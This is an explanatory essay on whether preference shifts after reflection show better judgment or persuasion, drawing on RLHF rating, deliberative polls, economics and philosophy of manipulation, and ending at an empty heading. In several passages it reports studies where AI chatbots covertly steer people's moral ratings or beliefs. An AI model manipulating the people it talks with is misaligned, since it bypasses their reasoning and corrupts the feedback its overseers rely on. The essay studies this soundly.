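# Telling improved judgment apart from persuasion when reflection changes preferences

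## Why a changed answer does not show a better judgment

People often change their answer to a question after they think about it, read a briefing, hear the arguments, or discuss it with other people or an AI system. Political scientists, economists and AI developers frequently prefer the later answer because they assume it reflects better judgment. Sometimes it does, but it may also reflect persuasion, tiredness, chance or a wish to please the researcher, and the answers alone do not show which of these caused the change.

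Suppose an AI developer trains its system by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's comparisons of the system's replies to adjust its behaviour. The developer shows 200 raters a question from a user who must decide whether to continue treatment for a dying father. Reply A favours continuing treatment and reply B favours comfort care. At first, 120 raters prefer A and 80 prefer B. The raters then read a briefing on end-of-life care, discuss the question with an AI system for twenty minutes and choose again. Forty switch from A to B, and 10 switch from B to A.

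| | Prefer A afterwards | Prefer B afterwards | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred A before | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Preferred B before | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total afterwards | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The majority has moved from A, which led by 60 per cent to 40, to B, which now leads by 55 to 45. *Net change* is the difference between the totals before and after. Here it is 30 raters, or 15 per cent of the group, because 40 moved to B and 10 moved to A. *Gross change* counts everyone who switched in either direction, which is 50 raters, or 25 per cent. An observer who saw only the totals, 120 to 80 before and 90 to 110 afterwards, could not work out the gross change. It could be as low as 30, if nobody moved to A, or as high as 190, if nearly everyone switched.

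### Terms

A *reflection procedure* is any step between a first and a second answer that is meant to improve the answer, such as time, information, argument, discussion or a review of one's own inconsistencies. In the example, the briefing and the discussion together form one procedure. A *shift* is the difference between a person's answers to the same question before and after a reflection procedure, whatever caused it. An *improvement* is a shift toward the answer that is better by a stated standard, made because the person judged better. If a rater clicks on B by mistake and B happens to be the better reply, the answer is better but the shift is not an improvement, because the rater's judgment did not get better.

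*Persuasion* is influence that moves a person toward a view someone else chose, whether by good reasons or by other means. It can therefore improve a person's judgment, as when a doctor uses sound evidence to talk a patient out of a false belief. *Manipulation* is influence that works by bypassing or misusing a person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) similarly treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the other person can scrutinise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead defines manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding. These definitions disagree about some cases. Guilt trips and nagging are easy to notice, yet people commonly call them manipulative, as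 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out. Philosophers have not settled on a single account.

### What could have moved fifty raters

The raters may have judged better the second time. One of them might have believed the hint of recovery in reply A until the briefing corrected it. Another might never have thought about such a decision before and used the twenty minutes to work out what mattered to her. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a method for training AI that is based on the premise that people form preferences this way in unfamiliar situations. A language model asks a person to criticise examples of an agent's behaviour, guesses which features the person has in mind, suggests others, and asks why these do or do not matter. In studies with 30 participants, a model that used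 these dialogues predicted the participants' own labels 9 to 12 per cent more accurately than a comparable model without them. But the participants gave those labels after the dialogue, so the predictions would also have improved if the dialogue had planted a view that the participant then expressed in the labels.

The AI system in the discussion may have steered the raters. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot instructed to push ratings above five down and ratings below five up. On those cases, low starting ratings, given by 26 people, rose on average from 3.19 to 4.44, and high ones, given by 47, fell from 7.48 to 6.98.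 Ratings hardly moved on comparison cases, where a different chatbot kept to non-moral conversation. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that people did not notice the influence, though this is indirect evidence. The study is small, and the chatbot pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but the researchers report that further checks excluded this explanation. If they are right, the chatbot's instructions determined which way the ratings moved, even though the new ratings looked like the result of reflection.

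The size of a shift also does not show whether good or bad means produced it. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking with an AI model that had a covert goal. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the goal without those tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. They call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" and avoid the word "manipulative", because the change may come from both manipulative and non-manipulative cues.

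Raters may also change their answers because they are tired. By the second choice they have read a briefing and held a long conversation, and some may pick whichever reply is shorter. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, faced a similar problem when they asked more than 400 people, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Some participants took fewer features of the patients into account in later sessions. People simplify in this way when they are tired, but also when they have worked out what they care about. A developer would want to ignore changes caused by fatigue and learn from settled preferences. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a record of choices, even one that covers several sessions, lacks the information needed to tell why a particular person changed.

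A rater's answer may also depend on who will see it or how it will be used. *Experimenter demand* is a change in answers caused by what participants think the researcher wants. A rater who has just read several pages on comfort care may well guess that the developer hopes for B. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), annotators who believe their answers will shape a learning system sometimes override their own judgment to instil a norm they think the system should have. In the paper's own experiments, changes to the interface and to the raters' training altered the preferences people expressed, although the underlying reward stayed the same.

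Then there is chance. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, warn against reading a before-and-after difference as a measure of persuasion, because each answer contains error. In simplified form, an answer at time *t* is

O<sub>t</sub> = s<sub>t</sub> + e<sub>t</sub>,

where s is the person's actual preference and e is whatever made the answer come out a little differently that day. Subtracting the first answer from the second gives

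O<sub>1</sub> − O<sub>0</sub> = (s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>0</sub>) + (e<sub>1</sub> − e<sub>0</sub>).

If a person's preference has not changed, any difference between their two answers comes only from the error in each answer. When those errors are independent and have equal variance, the variance of the difference is twice that of the error in a single answer.

By the same reasoning, chance can explain only some of the switching in the example. If a rater has a fixed probability *p* of choosing A on any occasion, the probability of choosing A and then B is p(1 − p), and so is the probability of choosing B and then A. Chance alone should therefore move about 25 of the 50 raters who switched in each direction. The actual split was 40 to 10 in favour of B, and chance would produce a split at least that lopsided towards B about once in 80,000 tries. Random switching could easily account for the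 ten raters who moved to A and about ten of those who moved to B, but hardly for the net change of 30.

Any of the other causes could account for those 30. The 30 raters may have come to understand the decision better. The AI system may have pressed for B, either with accurate facts about intensive care or with a frightening anecdote. B may have been the shorter reply, and 30 tired raters may have chosen it because it was easier, or 30 raters may have guessed what the developer wanted. Each of these explanations, or any mixture of them, would produce the same 80, 40, 10 and 70 in the table. The ten who moved to A may even have been the only people who thought harder.

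### Questions of fact and questions of value

Suppose the 200 raters had instead compared two replies about the safe dose of a painkiller, and a pharmacist could confirm that B was right. The developer could then count 40 people who moved to the right answer and 10 who moved away from it, and could judge the procedure by that balance without knowing why anyone switched. The balance would show whether the procedure tends to move people toward the right answer, but not whether each of the 40 had reasoned well, since people can be bullied into a true belief.

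The end-of-life question has no answer key. Using the raters' second answers as the standard would assume that those answers are better, which is the point in doubt, and medical experts have no special authority over how much pain an extra month of life is worth. Some of the disagreement is still factual. A rater who switched because the AI system gave a false survival rate made a mistake that anyone can check. But two raters who agree on every fact can still weigh the month against the pain differently, and in that case the standard for "better" is itself in dispute.

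First answers to such questions also tend to be less firm. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings record no settled preference. Some people have no opinion and answer to be cooperative, and others form a view on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Both are common in judgments about values, though the researchers accept that many simple comparisons of quality reflect stable preferences. When they removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A table of changed answers does not distinguish people who changed their minds from people who had no opinion to begin with.

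### Where considered answers count

The best-known procedure for producing considered answers is the *deliberative poll*, which James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, devised in 1988. A random sample of people answers a survey, reads balanced briefings and usually spends a weekend together. The participants talk in moderated small groups, where they draw up questions for competing experts and politicians, and then answer the same survey again. Organisers have held more than 150 of these polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the resulting changes "represent the conclusions the public would reach" if people could become better informed and more engaged. The evidence on that page consists of totals before and after. In South Korea in 2011, for instance, support for expanding the Gae-sung industrial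 complex rose from 46 to 78 per cent. That is a net change of 32 points, but anywhere from 32 to 76 per cent of the participants could have moved into or out of support to produce those totals.

A control group can help show that an event changed people's opinions, but not why. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, compared 348 people who attended a three-day deliberative poll near Brussels with 729 who answered surveys but did not attend. Relative to the control group, those who attended became more liberal on immigration, greener on climate change and more favourable to the European Union. This is good evidence that the event changed their opinions, although 600 people had been invited and those who came may have been readier to change their minds. Sanders then tested five possible explanations: the kind of person who attended, gains in political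 knowledge, the quality of discussion, pressure to conform within the small groups, and the influence of the experts and politicians. None was satisfactory. A policy maker who prefers the later opinions because they are better informed is therefore relying on an explanation that the study could not confirm.

Economists who measure welfare by how far people get what they prefer face a related choice about which preferences to count. A worker may pick one pension plan straight away and another after an hour with an adviser, and the estimate of the worker's welfare depends on which pick the economist uses.

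In AI training the effect is more direct. Even when raters mark how strongly they prefer one reply, developers have often reduced the mark to a binary signal, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. In the example, a developer who went by the majority of first answers would teach the system to favour A, and one who went by the second answers would teach it to favour B. Neither dataset would record why 50 people switched. For systems that shape the preferences they learn from, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests comparing how a person's preferences develop under the system with how they would have developed under a baseline, such as a human tutor, and capping both the total difference and the speed of change. This would restrain a manipulative system, but on its own it would also hold back a system that was correcting a large mistake, so a developer would still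 need a way to tell the two apart.

### Candidate tests

Researchers have proposed or used a number of tests for this purpose:

- Ask the question again with no reflection procedure in between, and see how many answers change anyway.
- Return weeks or months later and measure how much of the shift remains.
- See whether people who began on opposite sides have moved closer together.
- Check whether the people who learned most are the ones whose opinions changed.
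- Ask people whether they approve of their new view and, separately, of the way they came to hold it.
- Confront them with the strongest case against the new view and see whether they keep it.
- Have the same procedure argue for true answers and for false ones, and compare how far people move in each case.
- Try the procedure on questions that have an answer key before using it on questions of value.

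## Standards for calling a preference improved or manipulated

The raters' answers to the end-of-life question can't be checked against a correct one, so anyone who says their second answers are better has to explain what "better" means. Philosophers have offered two kinds of standard. By a *result standard*, a preference has improved if it is closer to what the person would want under ideal conditions, such as full information and clear thinking. By a *route standard*, whether it has improved depends on how she reached it, and in particular on whether the influence on her worked through her reasoning or bypassed it.

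### What people would want under ideal conditions

The least demanding ideal comes from the philosopher John Rawls, whose *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) sets out which moral judgments should count as evidence for moral principles. Rawls first defined a competent judge. Such a judge needs only normal intelligence, but he must also know how the world ordinarily works and the facts of the case, look for reasons on both sides, be willing to reconsider, allow for his own biases, and be able to imagine other people's interests as if they were his own. Rawls deliberately left the judge's conclusions out of this definition. He wanted to support principles by showing that competent people already judge in line with them, which would prove nothing if they counted as competent only because they accepted the principles.

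A competent person's judgment then counts as *considered* if it meets seven conditions:

1. The judge will not suffer for deciding one way or the other.
2. The judge does not stand to gain personally.
3. The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one that is not especially difficult.
4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side.
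5. The judge feels certain.
6. The judgment is stable, meaning that competent judges reach the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places.
7. The judge did not reach it by consciously applying ethical principles.

Rawls mostly idealises the setting, and an ordinary person could sometimes meet these conditions. The second answers of the 200 raters would still fail them, even if every rater were a competent judge, because the raters split 110 to 90. Rawls thought it unreasonable to have confidence in a judgment about which competent people disagree. The sixth condition therefore rules out many of the value disputes on which a developer would most want guidance.

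Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) idealised the judge much further. In his analysis, calling an act right means roughly that any ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, pictures each one as vividly as if seeing it, has no stake in the matter, feels no passion toward particular people, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth limited the observer's knowledge to non-moral facts because his definition of "right" would be circular if the observer already had to know what was right.

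Rawls and Firth wrote about moral judgments, and Richard Brandt and Peter Railton applied similar ideas to what a person has reason to want for herself. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, which means bringing the relevant facts and logic to mind repeatedly and vividly, at times when they can make a difference, without praise, blame or value judgments from a therapist. The facts are limited to what the science and public evidence of the day can supply. A rater who wants treatment continued because she grew up on stories of miraculous recoveries might find the desire fading as she pictures what intensive care usually involves for such a patient. If the desire did not fade, Brandt's test would give no grounds for calling it irrational.

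Railton's version, in *Moral Realism* (1986), allows for the fact that a fully informed person needs different things from an uninformed one. She would have no use for a briefing, for example, while an uninformed person might need one. Railton therefore imagined an adviser who is an idealised version of the person, with complete knowledge of herself and her circumstances and no faults of reasoning. The standard is what this adviser would want the actual person to want in her actual situation. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids.

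### Objections and replies

J. David Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), objected that the same fact can reach a person as a number, a picture or a story, and each may move her differently. There may therefore be no single answer to what she would want after vividly picturing the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a medical example in connection with manipulation. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive it than if they hear that 10 per cent die, though both figures state the same fact. A doctor who gives both figures must still give one of them first.

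David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that one person could take in everything an ideal self would have to know. To compare two lives fairly, she would need to know what it is like to live each one. But the experience of an Amish farmer who has never known another way of life is shaped partly by that ignorance, so someone who remembers other lives cannot have it. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel saw no reason to trust the reactions of someone who had just been through anything so strange.

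Connie Rosati raised another problem in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). What a person notices and enjoys in a life depends on her character, so a self that could appreciate every life would need traits she lacks. That self might be so unlike her that she would have no reason to care what it wanted.

A more general difficulty is that several idealisations can look equally good but give different answers, with nothing to decide between them. Suppose a rater spends a month with families who were grateful for a few extra weeks, then a month with families who wished they had stopped treatment sooner, while a second version of her does the same in reverse order. Both end up with the same information, yet one may favour reply A and the other reply B.

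More information cannot settle which version is right, since both versions already have all of it. The rater's present views about how to reflect may not settle it either, because she may be unsure whether to trust calm analysis or her feelings at the bedside. If her present views did settle it, she could never be wrong about how to reflect, even if she favoured a method that excluded unwelcome facts. Asking which method she would choose after ideal reflection doesn't help, because that assumes we already know what ideal reflection is. Almost any method would also pass this test, since someone converted at a retreat, for example, usually thinks well of the retreat afterwards.

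This difficulty does not arise in the same way with questions of fact. People trust a judgment of colour made in daylight because daylight helps them see what is there. David Enoch argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that those who think a person's attitudes make things valuable cannot justify ideal conditions in this way. If a preference is right only because the person would hold it under ideal conditions, those conditions cannot reveal that it was already right.

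These objections seriously weaken the claim that each person has one ideal self whose preferences define what is good for her. Nobody has shown that all reasonable idealisations would agree, though a defender can hope that they would. Partial agreement is a safer basis for judging preferences. If every reasonable way of informing a rater would remove her belief in a false survival rate, and her preference for A along with it, then that preference was a mistake, even if the idealisations disagree on other questions.

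Defenders can also require less knowledge. Brandt's reliance on publicly available evidence does not require anyone to live every possible life, and an adviser who corrects only the errors that bear on the choice at hand would know even less. But more of a person's existing preferences then go unchallenged, including some she would drop if she knew more. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked how different the purposes of idealisation can be in such a theory. Correcting a survival rate differs from giving someone a new character, and the objections from Sobel and Rosati apply mainly to the latter.

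In response to Rosati's worry about authority, a person could take her ideal self's advice without treating it as final, as people often do with advice from someone who knows more. She would then have to decide how far to follow that advice, so the standard alone would no longer settle which preference is better.

### How the person came to change

A route standard avoids the need to work out what an ideal self would want, but it requires an account of which influences are illegitimate. The main accounts of manipulation disagree about that.

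One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as people commonly imagine. Read literally, though, this account covers very little. It excludes even exaggeration and guilt trips, because they still give a person something to deliberate about. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a looser version, which defines manipulation as hidden influence that the person hasn't noticed and could not easily notice. This definition would cover the chatbot in the study by Teng and colleagues if participants really did not notice its influence, but it leaves out open nagging. A third version counts any non-rational influence, which is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it would include graphic pictures of the damage done by smoking, and even dressing well for an interview.

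Another idea is that manipulation is a kind of trickery. In an influential version by the philosopher Robert Noggle, the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, by focusing too much on something that matters little to the choice. This account could cover an AI system that uses a true but very unusual story about intensive care to frighten a rater into choosing B. *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that the trickery account avoids the counterexamples that undermined the bypassing and hidden-influence accounts, but fails as well. The account has particular trouble with charm, nagging and emotional blackmail, which need not involve anything false or misleading.

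Supporters of the trickery account also disagree about whether the influencer must regard the belief or emotion as faulty. It may be unclear whether an AI system has any view about that. Michael Klenk's account may be easier to apply because it defines manipulation as a kind of carelessness. The manipulator uses a method without regard to whether it shows the person reasons for what she is being led to think, feel or do. A system rewarded in training only for changing people's ratings might well fit that description.

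Manipulation may also consist of pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced she needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way.

Others have looked for what trickery and pressure have in common. Noggle has more recently proposed that both cause mistakes, in that trickery produces a faulty belief, desire or emotion, and pressure gets a person to act against her own judgment. Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator deliberately interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "reasons" could mean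 moral or self-interested reasons, and either the reasons a person actually has or those she thinks she has. Trickery raises the same problem, because calling a rater too frightened of intensive care requires a view of how frightening it ought to be. Route standards therefore do not entirely avoid questions of value.

An experimenter may not need a definition of manipulation. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature of an influence that makes people call it manipulative, and then asking whether that feature is a problem. Researchers can, for example, record false statements, flattery and hidden goals.

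John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) focuses on the person influenced instead of the influencer. It holds that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to that process. It also requires that nothing suppressed her ability to reflect, and that her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. Some earlier accounts required only that she endorse the desire on reflection, but whatever gave her the desire may also have led her to endorse it.

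This condition can wrongly reject some preferences and wrongly accept others. A child may resent years of compulsory piano practice and grow into an adult who loves to play, while someone brought up to defer to others may find nothing in her upbringing to reject. The condition also depends on how a person would have reacted if she had paid attention to the process. Her reaction may vary with how she learned about it, so Velleman's objection applies here too.

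### Flattery and a fair debate

Suppose an AI system gives a rater accurate facts about comfort care and adds that perceptive people like her usually see its advantages. She switches to B because she enjoys the compliment, though she would also have chosen B with full information and a clear head. Her new preference meets a result standard, but she reached it badly. In Renzo's terms, she did the right thing for the wrong reason. She also fails Christman's condition if she would have resisted once she saw how the compliment was influencing her.

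The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, so someone manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The manipulation benefits her and may be justified on balance, but the benefit does not make the method itself acceptable. It would still have been better to help her without manipulation.

Suppose another rater hears two honest experts debate the question. They have equal time, she can question both, and she has a week to think. Neither expert knows that a larger published study has corrected the survival figure they both rely on. She moves from A to B. Nobody tricked or pressured her, and she would find nothing to reject in how she changed her mind, but with the correct figure she would have stayed with A. If the larger study did not yet exist, Brandt's standard would accept her new preference, because it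 uses only available evidence, but Railton's fully informed adviser would still reject it.

Neither change is an improvement as defined earlier, because the first rater did not judge better and the second did not reach a better answer. *Constructive Alignment* similarly combines the two kinds of standard. It calls for AI systems to influence people's values only in ways that keep those values endorsed on reflection, grounded in evidence and protected from manipulation.

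### Wrong facts, poor choices and wrong objectives

Economists face the same problem when they want to help people choose better without imposing their own preferences. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) calls a choice *improvable* if a planner would choose differently given the same information as the person, full knowledge of her objectives and a perfect ability to choose. This standard is narrower than Railton's because the planner has no extra facts. It also covers choices that are not mistakes. A shortcut may be sensible for someone who wants to save effort, even though a planner with unlimited patience could do better.

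In their framework, the best choice solves

max<sub>x ∈ X</sub> u(F(· | x, I)).

Here X is the set of options and x is one of them. F gives the probabilities of the consequences of choosing x, given the information I, and u ranks those prospects by what the person ultimately cares about. A decision can go wrong in three ways:

- *Characterisation failure*: the person misunderstands the choice. She overlooks an option, or has the wrong idea of what an option would lead to.
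- *Optimisation failure*: she understands the options and has the right objective, but does not find or choose the best option.
- *Judgment failure*: she pursues some other objective, v, instead of u.

A rater who believes a false survival rate has misunderstood the choice. A rater who knows the facts but picks the shorter reply because she is tired has chosen badly among the options. A rater who gives too little weight to an extra month of life has the wrong objective. Any of these raters might still pick the better reply by luck, so a faulty decision process does not prove that the choice was wrong.

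Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever prove the third kind of failure. Suppose a researcher claims that people drink too many sugary drinks because they give too little weight to their health. The researcher could show that people ignore health effects they care about, underestimate the risks, or do not realise what those risks mean for the length and quality of their lives, but each of these would be a misunderstanding. If someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, facts she already accepts cannot prove her wrong.

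Argument may still change her mind. A rater who chose comfort care for a stranger might realise that she would want treatment continued for her own father. If she could see no relevant difference between the two men, this would reveal a tension in her views, but it would not show which view to give up. Similarly, if she learns that she adopted an objective because of flattery, she has reason to reconsider it, but she may decide to keep it. Reasonable idealisations are also most likely to diverge on objectives, because facts and logic do not settle which objectives to choose. A developer can therefore expect evidence to reveal misunderstandings and some careless choices, but not wrong objectives.

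### What the measurable tests stand in for

Nobody can observe an ideal self, and researchers rarely see exactly how an influence worked on someone. The candidate tests therefore measure things that may indicate whether a preference meets one of these standards.

| Test | What it stands in for |
|---|---|
| Ask again with no reflection procedure | Neither standard directly. It helps show whether there is a real change to explain |
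| Measure what remains after weeks or months | A result standard: Rawls's requirement that a judgment be stable over time |
| See whether people who began on opposite sides move closer | A result standard: Rawls's agreement among competent judges, and the hope that different idealisations agree |
| Check whether those who learned most are those who changed | Both: Brandt's exposure to facts, and a route through information instead of pressure |
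| Ask about approval of the new view and of the way it arose | Approval of the view stands in for a result standard, and approval of the process for Christman's condition |
| Present the strongest case against the new view | A result standard: Brandt's requirement that a desire survive relevant facts and logic |
| Have the procedure argue for true and for false answers | A route standard: whether the influence works by helping people respond to good reasons |
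| Try the procedure on questions with an answer key | A result standard, but only for questions of fact. Using it for questions of value assumes that the procedure works equally well there |

When economists screen choices for errors using the approach that Bernheim and colleagues describe, evidence of a misunderstanding is a reason not to treat a choice as a guide to what the person wants. Finding no such evidence does not show that the choice was sound, because the test may have missed some other error. False alarms are therefore the greater worry, since they lead economists to discard preferences that people may hold for good reasons. A developer who screened the raters' answers this way could justify setting some of them aside, but could not certify the rest as improvements.

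## Noise, fatigue and experimenter demand

Some of the 50 raters who switched would have switched even without a briefing or a discussion. A shift caused by the measurement itself, through noise, fatigue or experimenter demand, is an *artefact*. Researchers need to know roughly how large the artefacts are before they ask whether the rest of the shift reflects better judgment.

### The noise floor

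The *noise floor* is the share of answers that change when people answer the same question again with no reflection procedure in between. Keswani and colleagues measured something close to it by repeating some choices in their kidney study. In each session, participants made 60 choices between two patients, each with eight features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Six choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a random order so that people would not recognise them. The sessions were about two days apart. Among the 404 people who completed at least three, answers to a repeated choice varied between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average. They varied least when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and more when the features conflicted.

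The researchers call their measure *response stability*:

RS = (times the person gave her usual answer) / (times she saw the choice).

Someone who sees a choice ten times and picks the same patient eight times scores 0.8, and the lowest possible score is 0.5. The 6 to 20 per cent is therefore how often people depart from their usual answer. If a person does so with probability *q* on each occasion, two of her answers differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 11 per cent when q is 6 per cent and 32 per cent when q is 20 per cent. The group average would be somewhat lower, because some people are steadier than others. A before-and-after study compares two answers, so its noise floor is closer to these higher figures.

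Suppose the noise floor for the end-of-life question is 10 per cent. Of the 120 raters who first preferred A, about 12 would switch to B by chance, and of the 80 who first preferred B, about 8 would switch to A. If 40 raters moved to B and 10 moved to A, subtracting the chance switches leaves 28 and 2, although it doesn't identify which raters switched by chance. The 2 could easily be noise, since chance alone could have moved anywhere from 3 to 13 raters to A. Chance would rarely have moved more than 18 to B, well below the 40 who moved. If anything, 28 is too low, because some raters whom the discussion had won over to B will have clicked on A by accident.

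With a noise floor of 32 per cent, the same calculation would attribute 38 of the 40 moves to B to chance. But chance should then also have moved about 26 raters to A, and only 10 moved that way. Either 32 per cent is too high for this question, or the discussion kept some raters at B who would otherwise have switched to A. A noise floor from another study cannot show which explanation is right, so a developer has to measure it on the same question, with similar people and a similar gap between answers.

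### Wavering and simplifying

A person may give different answers because she wavers or because she has started to decide in a different way. To separate these, Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, which estimated how much weight she gave to each feature. They then had the models from two sessions predict 10,000 random new choices, and measured how often the predictions agreed beyond what chance would produce:

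MS = (p<sub>obs</sub> − p<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>exp</sub>).

Here p<sub>obs</sub> is the share of predictions that agree and p<sub>exp</sub> is the share that would agree by chance. If two models agree on 85 per cent of choices and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, their *model stability* is 0.7. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew. The researchers split participants at the median on each measure, into four groups.

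| Repeated answers | Fitted model | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | The model became simpler, and the most important feature gained weight |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | The model also became simpler, from a more complicated start |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | The model used many features throughout and changed little |
| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | The model used many features throughout, and their weights moved around |

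People who are simplifying should have models that rely on fewer features and fairly steady repeated answers, while random choice should produce unsteady answers and no trend toward a simpler model. These patterns are far from conclusive, though. Each model is based on only 60 choices, so a person who answers erratically will get a different model every session even if her priorities never change. People with less steady answers did tend to have less steady models. The 153 people in the last row may have been revising their values, but they may also have been choosing carelessly, and they took less time over each choice than the 55 in the row above.

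Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise, because answers varied more when a person found the choice difficult. But pure noise would produce the same pattern, since a small random influence is most likely to change a choice when the options are nearly tied.

The people whose models became simpler still rated many features as important at the end of the fifth session, although their choices depended on only a few. This is weak evidence that they were tired rather than settled in their priorities, because they would presumably have rated the other features lower if they had decided those features did not matter. But people often describe their own choices inaccurately, and the study did not test fatigue directly.

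### Regression to the mean

An extreme first answer is often extreme partly by accident, and the accident is unlikely to happen again. The second answer therefore tends to be closer to the average, even if the person's view has not changed. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Suppose ratings on a nine-point scale average 5, and 80 per cent of the variation between people reflects real differences, with error making up the rest. The expected second rating is then

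E(O<sub>1</sub>) = 5 + 0.8 × (O<sub>0</sub> − 5),

where O<sub>0</sub> is the first rating. People who first gave a 9 will average 8.2 the second time, and people who first gave a 1 will average 1.8. A researcher who followed only these two groups would think that both had become more moderate. The average for everyone would stay at 5, so the problem arises when researchers sort people by their first answers and report how far each group moved. Teng and colleagues had to rule it out for this reason, since they grouped moral ratings by whether they started high or low.

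Choices between two replies have the same problem. With a flat noise floor of 10 per cent, chance moves 12 of the 120 raters who first chose A to B, and 8 of the 80 who first chose B to A, so A's lead appears to fall from 40 raters to 32 by chance alone. That would happen if everyone answered carefully the first time, but a fifth of the raters were tired the second time and chose at random. If people are equally careful both times, chance moves about ten raters each way, which leaves 30 moves to B and none to A that chance doesn't explain.

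The difference is small here, but it grows when one side starts with a large majority. If 180 of the 200 raters had first preferred A and the noise were the same on both occasions, a 10 per cent floor would again mean about ten switches each way, which is half of the 20 raters who started with B. A researcher who expected only 10 per cent of those 20 to switch would report that the procedure had converted the other eight, when all ten switches were noise. Researchers should therefore measure the noise floor separately for people who start with each answer.

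### Fatigue and practice

Repetition can make answers worse, because people get tired, or better, because they get used to the task. *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024) found clear signs of improvement with practice. In laboratories in Scotland and Germany, 308 people chose between lotteries with money prizes. They saw the same 15 sets of lotteries five times each and never learned how any choice had turned out. The researchers checked whether the choices obeyed standard axioms of rational choice, such as transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.

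The share of people who violated transitivity at least once fell from 25 per cent in the first round to 12 per cent in the last. The share who reversed a preference between two lotteries from one set to another fell from 60 to 31.5 per cent, and the share who ever chose a lottery that was plainly worse than another on offer fell from 7 to 3 per cent. The average time for a decision dropped from 20.7 seconds to 8.1. People who became consistent had scored higher on a test of cognitive ability than people who stayed inconsistent.

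Tired people also speed up, so faster answers alone are weak evidence of better judgment. Better consistency makes random clicking an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that people were weighing the lotteries more carefully. In this experiment, someone could pass nearly every test by always choosing the lottery with the smallest chance of paying nothing, a rule that a tired person could follow at a glance. Practice and fatigue can therefore both produce quick, consistent choices, and people may be more consistent the second time simply because they have answered before. If raters became more consistent after a briefing, a developer would need to compare them with raters who answered twice without one before crediting the briefing.

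Careless answering is easier to detect, and in some groups it is common. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, gave online participants a paragraph that seemed to ask which news sites they liked but contained a hidden instruction to tick two particular options. About 10 per cent of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, missed the instruction, as did about 65 per cent of an online panel that resembled the US population. Someone who misses one instruction doesn't necessarily answer everything at random, but a rater who does choose at random between two replies will switch half the time. If a tenth of raters did this on both occasions, they would add about five percentage points to the noise floor.

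Keswani and colleagues removed 183 of their 1,410 participants for failing attention checks, and only 132 of the rest completed all five sessions. Their figure of 6 to 20 per cent therefore comes from people who paid attention and came back, and less patient raters would probably vary more.

### Answers that please the researcher

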